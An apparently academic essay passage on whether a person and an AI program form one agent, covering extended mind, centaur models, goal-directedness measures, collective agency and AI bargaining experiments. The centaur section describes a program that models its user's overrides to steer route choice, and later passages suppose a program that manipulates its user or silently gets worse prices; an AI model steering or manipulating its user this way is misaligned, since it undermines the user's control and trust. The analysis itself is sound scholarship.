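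Gertler also imagines that Otto puts the information into a robot that accompanies him. If stored information can be Otto's belief and can cause behaviour directly, it is hard to explain why the robot's movements are not Otto's behaviour. She concludes that only the thoughts and feelings a person is having at the moment are strictly part of the mind. This avoids both problems, but it means Inga's belief about the museum isn't strictly part of her mind until she recalls it. Clark and Chalmers consider that position extreme.

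### From notebooks to generative AI

A language model is harder to fit into this theory than a notebook. It may write an offer that the seller has never seen, so she can't have accepted it in the past. If she checks each offer before it goes out, she doesn't trust it automatically either.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that a person coupled with a language model can produce a new category of agency, "midtended" agency, which is closer to forming an intention than to using any earlier technology. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, place midtended creation between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend beyond the body. For example, a writer who starts a sentence and immediately accepts the model's suggested ending may not be able to tell whether she had meant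 to say that before she saw it. If a seller accepts a suggested price in the same way, it is hard to tell whether the price reflects a preference she already had.

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask in *ChatGPT, extended* whether a language model could be an extended system in its own right. They built "Digital Andy", which answers questions about the extended mind in Clark's style. They divided 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into short passages and stored them outside the model. When someone asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's prompt. Digital Andy needs this store to answer well, much as Otto needs his notebook, but Smart and colleagues conclude that it doesn't qualify as an extended system. Depending on an outside resource is therefore not enough, and showing that a person would do worse without a program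 doesn't establish that the two form one mind.

### Degrees of agency

Guns, notebooks and bargaining programs contribute very different amounts to what people do with them, so the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer treat agency as something technologies can have to different degrees. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) draws on this account to describe medical devices. A blood pressure monitor is passive, while a pacemaker intervenes by itself when something goes wrong. A wristband that changes its own warning settings in response to its wearer's body is "transactive", and controlling it requires several kinds of expertise.

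Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016), in *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications*, grade people and machines by what they can do in a network, how freely they can do it and how far they can influence others. By this measure, a temperature sensor has little agency, while a social media bot that poses as a person has much more. The relationship between a person and a machine can also vary by degree. Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues (2025), in *Extended Creativity*, distinguish creative work in which AI is a tool, a collaborator, or part of a single system with the person, where their separate contributions can no longer be told apart. On this account, the views of a program as an instrument, a partner and part of a larger agent could each be right about different uses of it.

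Kropp and Renner develop the idea of a combined agent through the case of Noah, a boy whose hand-washing during the COVID-19 pandemic became a compulsion. The case is a composite based on two research projects. Noah is offered a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance and alerts him when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge takes over. His washing is largely automatic, while the wristband may adapt as it collects more data, so we can't assume that the human part of the system always deliberates and the machine part always follows fixed rules. Kropp and Renner call what Noah, his therapists and the wristband do together "co-agency".

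Noah wants to wash when he is anxious, but he also wants to stop being someone who has to wash. The wristband is supposed to strengthen the second wish. Some goals form only as people use the wristband. Its alerts show the family which situations Noah finds stressful, and the family might start avoiding them. That would lower his stress, but the therapists would consider it a failure because avoidance would reinforce his fears.

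A model that fixed everyone's payoffs before Noah put on the wristband could miss such changes. But to describe what might go wrong, Kropp and Renner have to distinguish what the therapists want from what the family might come to want. Their case is a good argument against fixed preferences but a weaker one against separate preferences.

### One objective and two ways of sorting cases

With mathematical models, researchers can state more exactly what it means to treat the pair as a unit. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who either makes a decision or hands it to a program without checking the result. The person and the program have the same objective but different information, so they sort cases into different categories.

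Take a traveller who buys train tickets, and suppose these are the highest prices she should pay. All four cases are equally likely.

| Type of trip | Quiet week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | $10 | $20 |
| Business | $40 | $40 |

Only the traveller knows what type of trip she is making, and only the program knows whether the week is busy. The loss in each case is the squared difference between the chosen price limit and the right one.

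By herself, the traveller does best with a limit of $15 for personal trips, which is always $5 out and gives a loss of 25, and $40 for business trips, which gives no loss. Her average loss is 12.5. A program that had to handle every trip by itself would do best with the average for each type of week, $25 in quiet weeks and $30 in busy ones. It would be $15 out in quiet weeks and $10 out in busy ones, so its average loss would be (225 + 100)/2 = 162.5. That average is the same for personal and business trips, and higher than hers on both, so she would never use the program.

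A second program sets $10 in quiet weeks and $20 in busy ones, as if every trip were personal. By itself it does much worse, because it is wrong by $30 or $20 on business trips. But the traveller handles the business trips and leaves the personal ones to the program, which always gets them right.

| Program | Average loss by itself | Average loss of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Best by itself | 162.5 | 12.5 |
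| Best for the pair | 325 | 0 |

The second program can't observe whether a trip is personal, but its designer can plan for personal trips because those are the only ones the traveller hands over. Nobody wants to underpay for business travel, so the program's behaviour makes sense only as part of what the traveller and the program do together.

In an example from Greenwood and colleagues, a person and a program each sort cases into four categories. The program that performs best alone has an average loss of 202, which falls to 54.5 when it works with the person. The program that makes the best teammate has a higher loss alone, about 268, but a loss of only 5.3 in the team. Greenwood and colleagues also prove that finding the best teammate is computationally hard in general. A designer can repeatedly adjust the program to the cases that people hand over, but may end up with a design that no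 small change improves, even though a very different one would be better.

These results are a strong reason to judge the program by what the pair achieves. They don't show that the pair has preferences that its members lack, because the model assumes that both members have the same objective. That assumption could be false if the program came from a company that earned commission on expensive tickets. The traveller still decides when to delegate, and the model assumes she knows whether she or the program does better in each of her categories.

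### One unit with two best responses

Other models treat the pair as a unit containing two decision-makers. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) study "centaurs", which are part human and part AI. A centaur looks like a single entity from the outside, but the researchers describe it as "two agents acting as one". At each step the program proposes an action, and the person either lets it happen or accepts a penalty to override it.

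In their example, someone asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. People often give too much weight to rewards that are close. One way to model this is to divide the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + γt, where γ measures impatience. Suppose γ is 1, the doughnut is worth 6, the vegan meal is worth 10, and the restaurant is two steps beyond the shop. Five steps before the shop, the doughnut counts for 6/6 = 1 and the meal for 10/8 = 1.25, so the person prefers the meal. At the shop, the doughnut counts for 6 and the meal for 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so the person prefers the doughnut.

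A typical program instead reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each step. If it multiplies by 0.9, the meal counts for 8.1 at the shop, and it is worth more than the doughnut from any distance. If the program took the shortest route, the person would therefore override it to stop for a doughnut. A program that predicted this could propose a detour two steps longer, and the person might accept it because saving two steps isn't worth the trouble of overriding. In simulations, Çelikok and colleagues found that a program with a model of the person could steer that person towards better decisions when their incentives allowed it.

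An observer would see one car take one route, but to predict that route they would need to know how the person and the program each value rewards over time, and how difficult an override is. If overriding became easier, the car might end up at the doughnut shop even though neither the person's nor the program's preferences had changed. Treating the centaur as one agent with one utility function would not explain why the destination changed.

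Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026), in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory*, go further and let control shift between the person and the program. Each proposes an action, and a rule selects which one to carry out. The rule depends on how differently the two have behaved so far, measured on a scale from 0 (identical patterns of choice) to 1 (no actions in common). If the person has chosen the first of two actions 80% of the time and the program has chosen it 20% of the time, the difference is about 0.28. A difference below one threshold counts as agreement, a difference above a second, higher threshold counts as disagreement, and a separate rule covers cases in between.

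The pair's choices may then fail to form a ranking, as one of their examples shows.

| Outcome | Person's utility | Program's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose the person controls the choices between A and B and between B and C, and picks A over B and B over C. The program controls the choice between C and A, and picks C. The pair's combined preferences are then circular, even though neither member's own preferences are, so a trader could exploit the pair.

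The circle appears because the observer combines choices made under different controllers. Anyone who knows who is in control each time can predict every choice from an ordinary utility function. A pair that shares control this way produces one stream of actions, but it isn't one agent in the sense that decision theory requires. Other pairs might qualify as one agent, and researchers have proposed formal ways to check whether a group behaves as if it had a single goal.

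### Differences and conflicts inside the unit

Critics object that the combined view treats people and things as the same. Engen and colleagues point out that actor-network theory gives machines the same weight as people, although in their view machines have no intentions or motives of their own. They still accept that machines can have agency, but trace a machine's purposes back to its designers.

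Latour replies that he doesn't deny the difference between people and objects, but refuses to assume it at the start because he wants to study how each gains abilities from the other. He allows that the difference may appear at the end. Kropp and Renner give the difference more weight, arguing that people can deliberately change technology, whereas technology can't change itself, and that people normally treat the human as the head of the system and the tool as its complement. This answers the objection but gives up much of what made the view radical, because the two parts don't depend on each other equally if one decides whether the other belongs in the system.

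The combined view can also hide one part's control over another. Gertler imagines a demon that controls Elsa's thoughts. The demon is always present, Elsa can't help believing what it makes her believe, and she once agreed to this because she mistakenly trusted it. The demon therefore seems to meet the conditions that make Otto's notebook part of his mind. But if Elsa wonders whether something outside her controls her thoughts, the answer ought to be yes. Those conditions would also make a program part of its user if it manipulated the user thoroughly enough, and a description of the combined system would then leave out the manipulation.

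A defender can answer that the human and machine need not always be treated as one unit. Latour describes an overhead projector that nobody notices during a lecture. When it breaks down, the people in the room see a lens, a bulb and a group of repairers, each with a separate part to play. He concludes that the number of actors is not fixed. One could similarly treat a seller and her program as a unit while the sale goes well, and as two parties when something goes wrong.

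This works for failures that people notice. But a program that got its user a slightly worse price in every sale would never cause a breakdown, so nothing would prompt the user to look inside the unit. The two-player model is more useful here because the modeller starts by comparing the program's payoffs with the user's.

Blame is also harder to assign. Latour writes that all the people and things involved in an action share responsibility for it, but courts cannot punish objects such as guns. Kropp and Renner likewise think that responsibility belongs to the network rather than to separate individuals. They admit that when a network is poorly coordinated, its members know too little about one another to take responsibility for what it does.

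They answer that certain people authorise the use of AI, and that the AI is never one of them. If a clinic introduces the wristband without checking that it works for children, the people who approved it can be asked to justify that decision. This identifies who can answer for bringing the machine into the system, but it gives less guidance on how to divide the blame for one false alarm among the engineers who chose the sensors, the therapists who relied on the data and the parents who acted on the warning.

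## Agency as dependent on how a system is described

In Latour's example, an overhead projector counts as one thing while it works and as several when it breaks down. On a more general version of this view, the number of agents in any situation depends on how someone describes it, and no further fact settles whether the Camry's seller and her program are one agent or two. Some descriptions are still better than others, and defenders of the view usually judge a description by how well it predicts what a system will do.

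### The intentional stance

That standard comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict a system's behaviour. An observer who takes the physical stance reasons from the system's physical properties. One who takes the design stance reasons from what its designers built it to do. One who takes the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to the system and works out how it would act on them.

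Predicting the program that sells the Camry from the physical stance would mean following electric currents through a data centre. An engineer could take the design stance and reason from how the developers built and trained it. The buyer can do neither. But if the buyer assumes that the program wants a high price and believes the buyer is in a hurry, they can easily predict that it will hold out.

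*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing mental states such as goals to a system when this helps them predict its behaviour. His view is close to the behaviourist reading of preferences, but it gives a reason not to attribute preferences to everything. People can already predict how a rock will roll from gravity and the shape of the hill, so attributing a desire to reach the bottom doesn't improve the prediction. How much an attribution helps also depends on who is predicting. An engineer who can run a copy of the bargaining program gains less from attributing desires to it than the buyer does.

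### Choices behind a judgement of agency

Abel and colleagues argue that the other parts of agency also depend on how a system is described. They start from four conditions, based largely on a 2009 account by Xabier Barandiaran and others: an agent has a boundary between itself and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

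The boundary between agent and environment is the easiest case of this dependence on description, as Bohr's example of the stick shows. With software, the choice of boundary can change which behaviour counts as best. Researchers often shrink a video game's screen image before a learning program processes it. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that one can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game.

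In a game adapted from one of Jiang's examples, the player chooses between a long path and a short one, then reaches two doors, one of which hides a prize. The prize is behind the left door 90% of the time after the long path and 60% of the time after the short path. A tiny mark shows which door hides the prize, but the mark disappears when the image is shrunk.

| Where the shrinking belongs | Best behaviour | Chance of the prize |
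|---|---|---|
| In the program, which receives the full image | Either path, then the marked door | 100% |
| In the game, which supplies only the small image | The long path, then the left door | 90% |

A program that takes the short path and always opens the left door wins 60% of the time under either description because, as Jiang notes, the average reward from a fixed way of behaving doesn't depend on the boundary. But the boundary determines what the program did wrong. The program took the wrong path if the shrinking belongs to the game, but if the shrinking belongs to the program, the path was fine and the mistake was throwing away the mark. The boundary also affects what choices reveal about preferences, because taking the long path is evidence of wanting the prize if the player can't see the mark, but not if it can.

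Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on where the explanation starts. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. The bird seems to be the source of its movement, and the wall does not. A program that bargains for a seller is harder to classify, because it is the source of its offers if the explanation starts with the program, but the seller is the source if the explanation starts with her instructions.

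Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change in its behaviour. A program might lower its price by $200 whenever a buyer refuses an offer. It adapts if changing its offers is enough, but not if it would have to change the rule it follows. Abel and colleagues cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so it is more useful to ask what a system adapts to than whether it adapts.

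### A goal that fits any behaviour

Identifying a system's goals is an even harder problem, because its behaviour always fits more than one reward function. If a reward function gives every outcome 0, no choice is better than any other, so whatever the system does is optimal. AI researchers have known this since around 2000. A reward function that gives 1 for exactly what the system did and 0 for everything else also fits perfectly. Abel and colleagues note that one could say a broken thermostat, which always sets the temperature to 20°, has the goal of setting it to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

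An observer therefore can't identify a goal from behaviour alone. If the seller's program accepts $19,000, it may be maximising the price and predicting no better offer, or its goal may be to make any sale at all or to finish quickly. The observer needs a further principle for choosing among the goals that fit, such as a preference for simple ones.

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's standard into such a principle by measuring how much a goal improves predictions. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, but sometimes makes mistakes, can predict that it will move towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. The observer's score is the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does:

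0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A random guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. Using the goal to predict the mouse's choice improves on this by 0.19, which is the mouse's degree of goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

The zero reward function scores 0 on this measure. It is consistent with everything the mouse does, but it favours neither direction, so it predicts no better than a random guess. Adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive constant doesn't change the score, which is desirable because the preferences stay the same. But the score also stays the same when the multiplier is negative, which reverses the preferences, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69.

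The score still depends on the observer's choices. MacDermott and colleagues have to choose which variable is the decision and which outcomes might matter to the mouse. If they don't know the goal, they can search a set of utility functions for the one that predicts best, but they have to choose the set first. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions and options, reaching 10 × ln 4 ≈ 13.9 for ten decisions with four options each. A program that makes many offers can therefore score higher than the mouse without being more goal-directed.

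The score also depends on the circumstances. A wind-up mouse that always turns right scores 0 if the cheese changes sides at random, because assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help to predict its movements. If the cheese is always on the right, the same mouse scores 0.69, and someone would have to move the cheese to tell it apart from a real mouse.

### Finding agents in a causal model

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on experiments of this kind. It defines an agent as a system that would change its way of behaving if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider.

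Their example also uses a mouse between two squares, but this one stands on ice. It slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. Now the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two probabilities swap, and the mouse starts going left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed mostly on the right but the ice made it slip 75% of the time.

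Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If its choice of direction stops affecting anything, the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the direction as a decision and the cheese as its goal. They turn these tests into algorithms that label the decisions and goals in a causal model and assign connected ones to the same agent. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the algorithms recover the correct agents.

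Whether a system counts as an agent depends on how much of its history the model includes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, a thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to earn more reward. Once training ends, the program's rule is fixed, so the agent is usually the training process as a whole.

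*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adopts nearly the same definition but treats adaptation as a matter of degree. It counts a language model's adjustment to earlier messages in a conversation as adaptation, although the model's parameters stay the same. So even people who share a definition can disagree about whether a trained model is an agent, depending on whether they treat the conversation as an input to a fixed rule or as something that changes the rule.

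The choice of variables matters just as much. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model leaves out a real decision but includes its direct effects, their method will label those effects as decisions. If the model leaves out what an agent ultimately values, the method will label the means as the goal. If the model of the mouse left out the cheese, for example, the mouse would appear to value its position for its own sake.

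Suppose the Camry's seller writes an instruction and her program follows it mechanically. Two models can predict the same offers but differ on what counts as a decision. In a model that includes the instruction, the instruction is the decision and the offers follow from it, which supports the instrument view. If the model starts with the offers, the program will seem to have goals, because its offers will look like decisions when they change each time the seller rewrites the instruction in response to new circumstances.

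The method also has trouble counting agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an assistance game like the one with paperclips and staples. Because the human's and the robot's decisions serve the same goal, the method assigns them all to one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this incorrect and hope to fix it, but they knew to expect two agents because they had set up the example that way. On the frame-dependent view, the better question is whether a one-agent model would predict what the human and the robot do.

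### When a group counts as one agent

Miehling and colleagues argue that a system made up of people, AI agents and their surroundings can have a kind of agency of its own, with abilities that its members lack. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a way to check such claims. They compare a detailed model of every member of the group with a simpler one that replaces the group with a single agent. A translation between the two matches events and interventions in the detailed model to those in the simpler one.

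To run the test, an analyst makes a change in the detailed model, works out what the members do, and translates the result. The analyst then makes the corresponding change in the simple model and works out what the single agent does. The group counts as a collective agent if the two results agree for every change the translation covers and the single agent responds rationally to some goal, which usually means making the best reply to its circumstances. The simple model must therefore be right about what the group would do if conditions changed, as well as match its past behaviour.

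The main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's payoff is the predicted reward, while the critic's payoff rises as its squared error falls, so neither has the true reward as its goal. If the critic stopped updating its predictions, the actor would keep maximising them even after they became false. The critic could score perfectly by always predicting a reward of 0, as long as the reward was always 0.

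Suppose such a system steers a delivery robot that can take route A or route B. It arrives on time 30% of the time by route A and 90% of the time by route B. It receives a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.8 if it is on time and 0.2 if it is late. The critic makes its average squared error as small as possible by predicting the average reward. For route A this is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38,

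and for route B it is 0.74. The table adds two changes. In the first, roadworks cut the chance of arriving on time by route B to 10%. In the second, there are no roadworks, but the chances of a reward for being on time and being late are swapped.

| Circumstances | Predicted reward, route A | Predicted reward, route B | Actor's choice | Choice of a single agent that maximises true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
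| Original | 0.38 | 0.74 | B | B |
| Roadworks on route B | 0.38 | 0.26 | A | A |
| Rewards swapped | 0.62 | 0.26 | A | A |

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the last two columns agree for all values of these probabilities. Both models are accurate, but the detailed model has two agents with different goals, while the simple model has one agent with a third goal.

The simple model also resolves a puzzle about such systems' incentives. Kenton and colleagues credit the AI researcher Paul Christiano with noticing that a seemingly reasonable diagram, in which only the critic was an agent, implied that the system had no incentive to influence its surroundings. In practice the system does try to influence them, since that is how it gets more reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested describing the system as one agent instead, and Jørgensen and colleagues gave the argument for doing so.

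The proof relies on the critic predicting accurately for both routes, including the one the actor doesn't take. A real critic that wrongly predicted 0.3 for route B might never correct the error, because the actor would keep choosing route A. The pair would then not act like an agent that maximises true reward. The simple model also leaves out the critic, so an engineer who wanted to predict the effects of tampering with the critic's predictions would need the model with two agents.

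### Ruling out empty agents

The zero reward function is a problem here too, because any behaviour is a best response to the circumstances if utility is the same whatever happens. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two sets of circumstances, even when it has the same information at the moment of choice. A rock fails this condition, but the condition is fairly weak. A device with a constant utility function would still meet it if the device changed its rule for no purpose, so one also has to ask whether the supposed goal predicts how the behaviour changes.

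Jørgensen and colleagues then prove a limit on when agency can appear at a higher level. Suppose the parts that make up a group's decision all follow fixed rules, which stay the same however the rest of the world works. Suppose also that the simple model keeps all the information on which those parts base their choices, and that every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. Then the group can't be a non-trivial agent, because the parts always do the same thing when given the same information, and so does the group.

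The requirement about information keeps a modeller from mistaking the effect of missing data for agency. Suppose a program always offers a discount when a buyer mentions a rival car. If the simple model records the buyer's offers but not the messages, the program will seem to treat identical offers differently and to have changed its rule.

The proposition could help people make sure that a group of simple programs has not become an agent with a goal of its own. It is harder to apply to language models that adjust to a conversation. Their rules are fixed if the whole conversation counts as input, but a simple model of them would then have to keep everything in the conversation that affects what they do. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the result as a first example and say a more complete theory is needed.

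### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues use a simulation to test when it is accurate to say that a country wants something. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world's total. The researchers then made pollution less attractive to citizens by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would pollute. The simple model treats each country as one agent whose utility function has the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 changes in citizens' preferences to translate each into a change in the countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 new changes.

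The comparison covers three voting rules. Under the first, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level that maximizes its citizens' total utility. Under the second, the country adopts the median vote. Under the third, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The errors below are totals for the five countries, and the baseline is a forecast that ignores the change in citizens' preferences.

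| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result is unsurprising, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as a country's utility in the simple model, so an exact translation exists. The median vote is a better test, because no formula guaranteed that the countries would behave like single agents. Treating them as single agents still removed most of the error.

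Under random dictatorship, treating countries as agents worked worse than ignoring the change. Someone who knew which citizen was in charge could treat the country as an agent with that citizen's preferences, just as someone who knows who controls a human-machine pair can predict its circular choices. Without that knowledge, the researchers found no stable set of preferences that predicted the country's choices well. Their network didn't learn a translation, though one may still exist. All the citizens in the simulation had preferences of the same general form, which probably made it easier to treat a country as a person.

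### What a seller and her program would have to do

The same test could apply to a person and an AI assistant. In a hypothetical case, the Camry's seller can trade the car in for $18,000, and her program sells it for $20,000. A single agent that wanted as much money as possible would have done the same, but so would a program that counts any sale as a success. An observer has to change the circumstances to tell these explanations apart.

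| Change | What one agent that maximises money would do | How the pair might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The trade-in price rises to $20,500 | Trade the car in | The program still sells for $20,000 |
| The seller meets someone who will pay $21,000 | Sell to that person | She doesn't tell the program, which closes the sale at $20,000 |
| The program learns that the buyer can't wait past Friday | Hold out for more | The seller, who doesn't know this, tells the program to accept |

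The pair would pass only if it responded to each change as one agent would. In the one-agent model it doesn't matter whether the seller or the program learns a fact, so in practice they would have to share what they know and act on it in time. An observer could revise the model after a failure, perhaps by adding a penalty for communication, but the revised model would then have to predict what the pair does after the next change.

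Two agents would not count as one merely because they share the same preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two agents with the payoffs of the Hi-Lo game, who can both end up choosing low if each plays a best reply to the other. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose high, so the pair fails the test of behaving like one. It passes if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt, or if both use team reasoning.

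The actor and the critic are the opposite case, because they have different goals but count as one agent. So a person and a program could have distinct preferences and still act as a single agent, or have identical preferences and not act as one. An alignment score like the one Sourbut and colleagues calculate therefore can't show whether two parties form a collective agent.

### A property of the system or of the observer?

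In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2025), Kagan, Earp and colleagues object that frame-dependence "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They also doubt that behaviour is reliable evidence of agency, since the best poker player may lose to bad luck and two systems that behave alike may work very differently inside.

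Kagan and colleagues propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems react to inputs and have no memory. Class II systems have a memory but combine old and new information by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rule. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, although belonging to that class doesn't guarantee agency.

This test avoids guessing at a system's goals, but it still requires drawing a boundary around the system. Suppose a seller edits her program's fixed rules after every sale. The program alone is at most a Class II system, while the seller and the program together are a Class III system. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its environment can be unclear, especially when one system operates inside another. They also list the on/off thermostat as Class I and the "bang-bang"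 thermostat, which also only switches on and off, as Class II, possibly because they describe the second as part of a feedback loop.

Defenders of frame-dependence can also reply that a feature may depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the seats and another relative to the platform, and anyone can measure both. Similarly, once someone has chosen the variables, the boundary and the standard of adaptation, experiments can show whether a system meets the conditions for agency.

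Some frames also predict much better than others. An observer can predict the mouse's movements by assuming that it wants cheese, but not by assuming that its reward is always zero. Treating countries as agents works well under median voting and badly under random dictatorship, and this difference comes from the voting rule, not the observer's taste. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames, but leave developing and comparing such principles to later research.

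A mentalist will find this unsatisfying, because a description can predict behaviour well without identifying the inner states that cause it. Two different descriptions can also predict equally well. The one-agent and two-agent models of the delivery robot predict the same route in every row of the table, so an observer who only wants to know the route can use either.

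## Experiments on delegation: the user, the model or both

When two descriptions of delegated bargaining predict the same behaviour, an experimenter can test them by changing either the person who writes the instructions or the model that carries them out. If the model is a separate agent with its own preferences, replacing it should change the outcome even when the instructions stay the same. If the model is an instrument, the outcome should depend on the user. If the two act jointly or form a single system, the outcome should depend on the pairing.

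The table shows these three patterns for the sale of the Camry, with invented prices.

| Instructions and model | Only the user matters | Only the model matters | Only the pairing matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, model X | $21,000 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Firm, model Y | $21,000 | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| Friendly, model X | $19,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Friendly, model Y | $19,000 | $19,000 | $21,000 |

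In the last column, the average price is $20,000 for both firm and friendly instructions, and for both models X and Y, so only someone who knew both the instructions and the model could predict the price.

None of these patterns would settle the argument alone. A better tool can improve results without having preferences, as a sharper saw does. A lawyer's results depend on the client's instructions even though the lawyer has preferences. A tool can also suit some users better than others without being a partner, as left-handed scissors do. The size of each effect also depends on what the experimenter varies. If everyone uses the same model, differences between models can't explain any of the differences in price.

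### One goal and many sets of instructions

Imas, Lee and Misra gave all participants the same goal but had them write their own instructions. Each participant wrote one "strategic playbook" for a program selling the Camry and another for a program buying it. They all knew that the car had 45,000 miles and no reported accidents, and that the fallback prices were $18,000 for the seller and $22,000 for the buyer. They could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their playbooks. Their programs then bargained with other participants' programs over several rounds.

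The bonus was a participant's average gain as buyer and seller, divided by 1,000. Someone whose programs gained $2,500 as seller and $1,500 as buyer would earn $2. For comparison, people also negotiated over the same car directly with each other, in real time and under similar rules.

The programs' deals were spread at least as widely as those of people bargaining for themselves, who most often split the $4,000 evenly. If one model were pursuing one goal for everybody, its deals might be expected to look alike. Some of the spread comes from chance, because a language model given the same instructions twice may bargain differently. But Imas and colleagues attributed 73% of the variation to the individuals behind the programs, according to the organiser's notes on a talk Imas gave in January 2026.

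Imas and colleagues report in slides that personal traits explained about 16.9% of the variation and the text of the instructions explained 63%. They represented each text by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures roughly what a passage means. The two shares overlap, so they can't be added together. The programs had no information about their users' traits, so those traits could affect a price only through what the users wrote.

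The instrument view predicts this pattern. The small effect of better models, which the slides describe as "not much of a difference", also supports that view. But an average can hide the benefit of a better model, because the buyer's gain is the seller's loss. If both sides switch to a stronger model, the price may stay the same even though either side would have gained by switching alone.

Since all the participants had the same goal, the spread reflects how people instruct a program rather than what they want from it. Suppose one seller tells the program to open at $22,000 and lower the price slowly, and another tells it to be pleasant and find a fair price. Both want as much money as possible, but the second may well get less. An economist who inferred the sellers' preferences from the programs' behaviour would wrongly conclude that the second seller cared less about money. The experiment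 therefore shows that programs transmit instructions, which is a weaker result than showing that they transmit preferences.

The bonus may not have fully replaced participants' own tastes. Even someone who won the full $4,000 in both roles would have earned only $4, so a participant who disliked hard bargaining could give up $500 in each role and lose just 50 cents.

Imas and colleagues call the ability to get a program to pursue one's goal "machine fluency". It seems to differ from the ability to bargain, since some traits, including gender, were associated with better results when humans negotiated but worse results when programs did. A simple version of the instrument view, in which the program merely extends its user's bargaining skill, would not predict this reversal.

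### A market with two models

The model made a clear difference in Anthropic's market. In two of the market's four versions, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random and kept each person's belongings and instructions the same, it could compare how the same person did with each model.

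People with Opus completed about two more deals than they did with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. The gap was widest when the two sides had different models. Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers.

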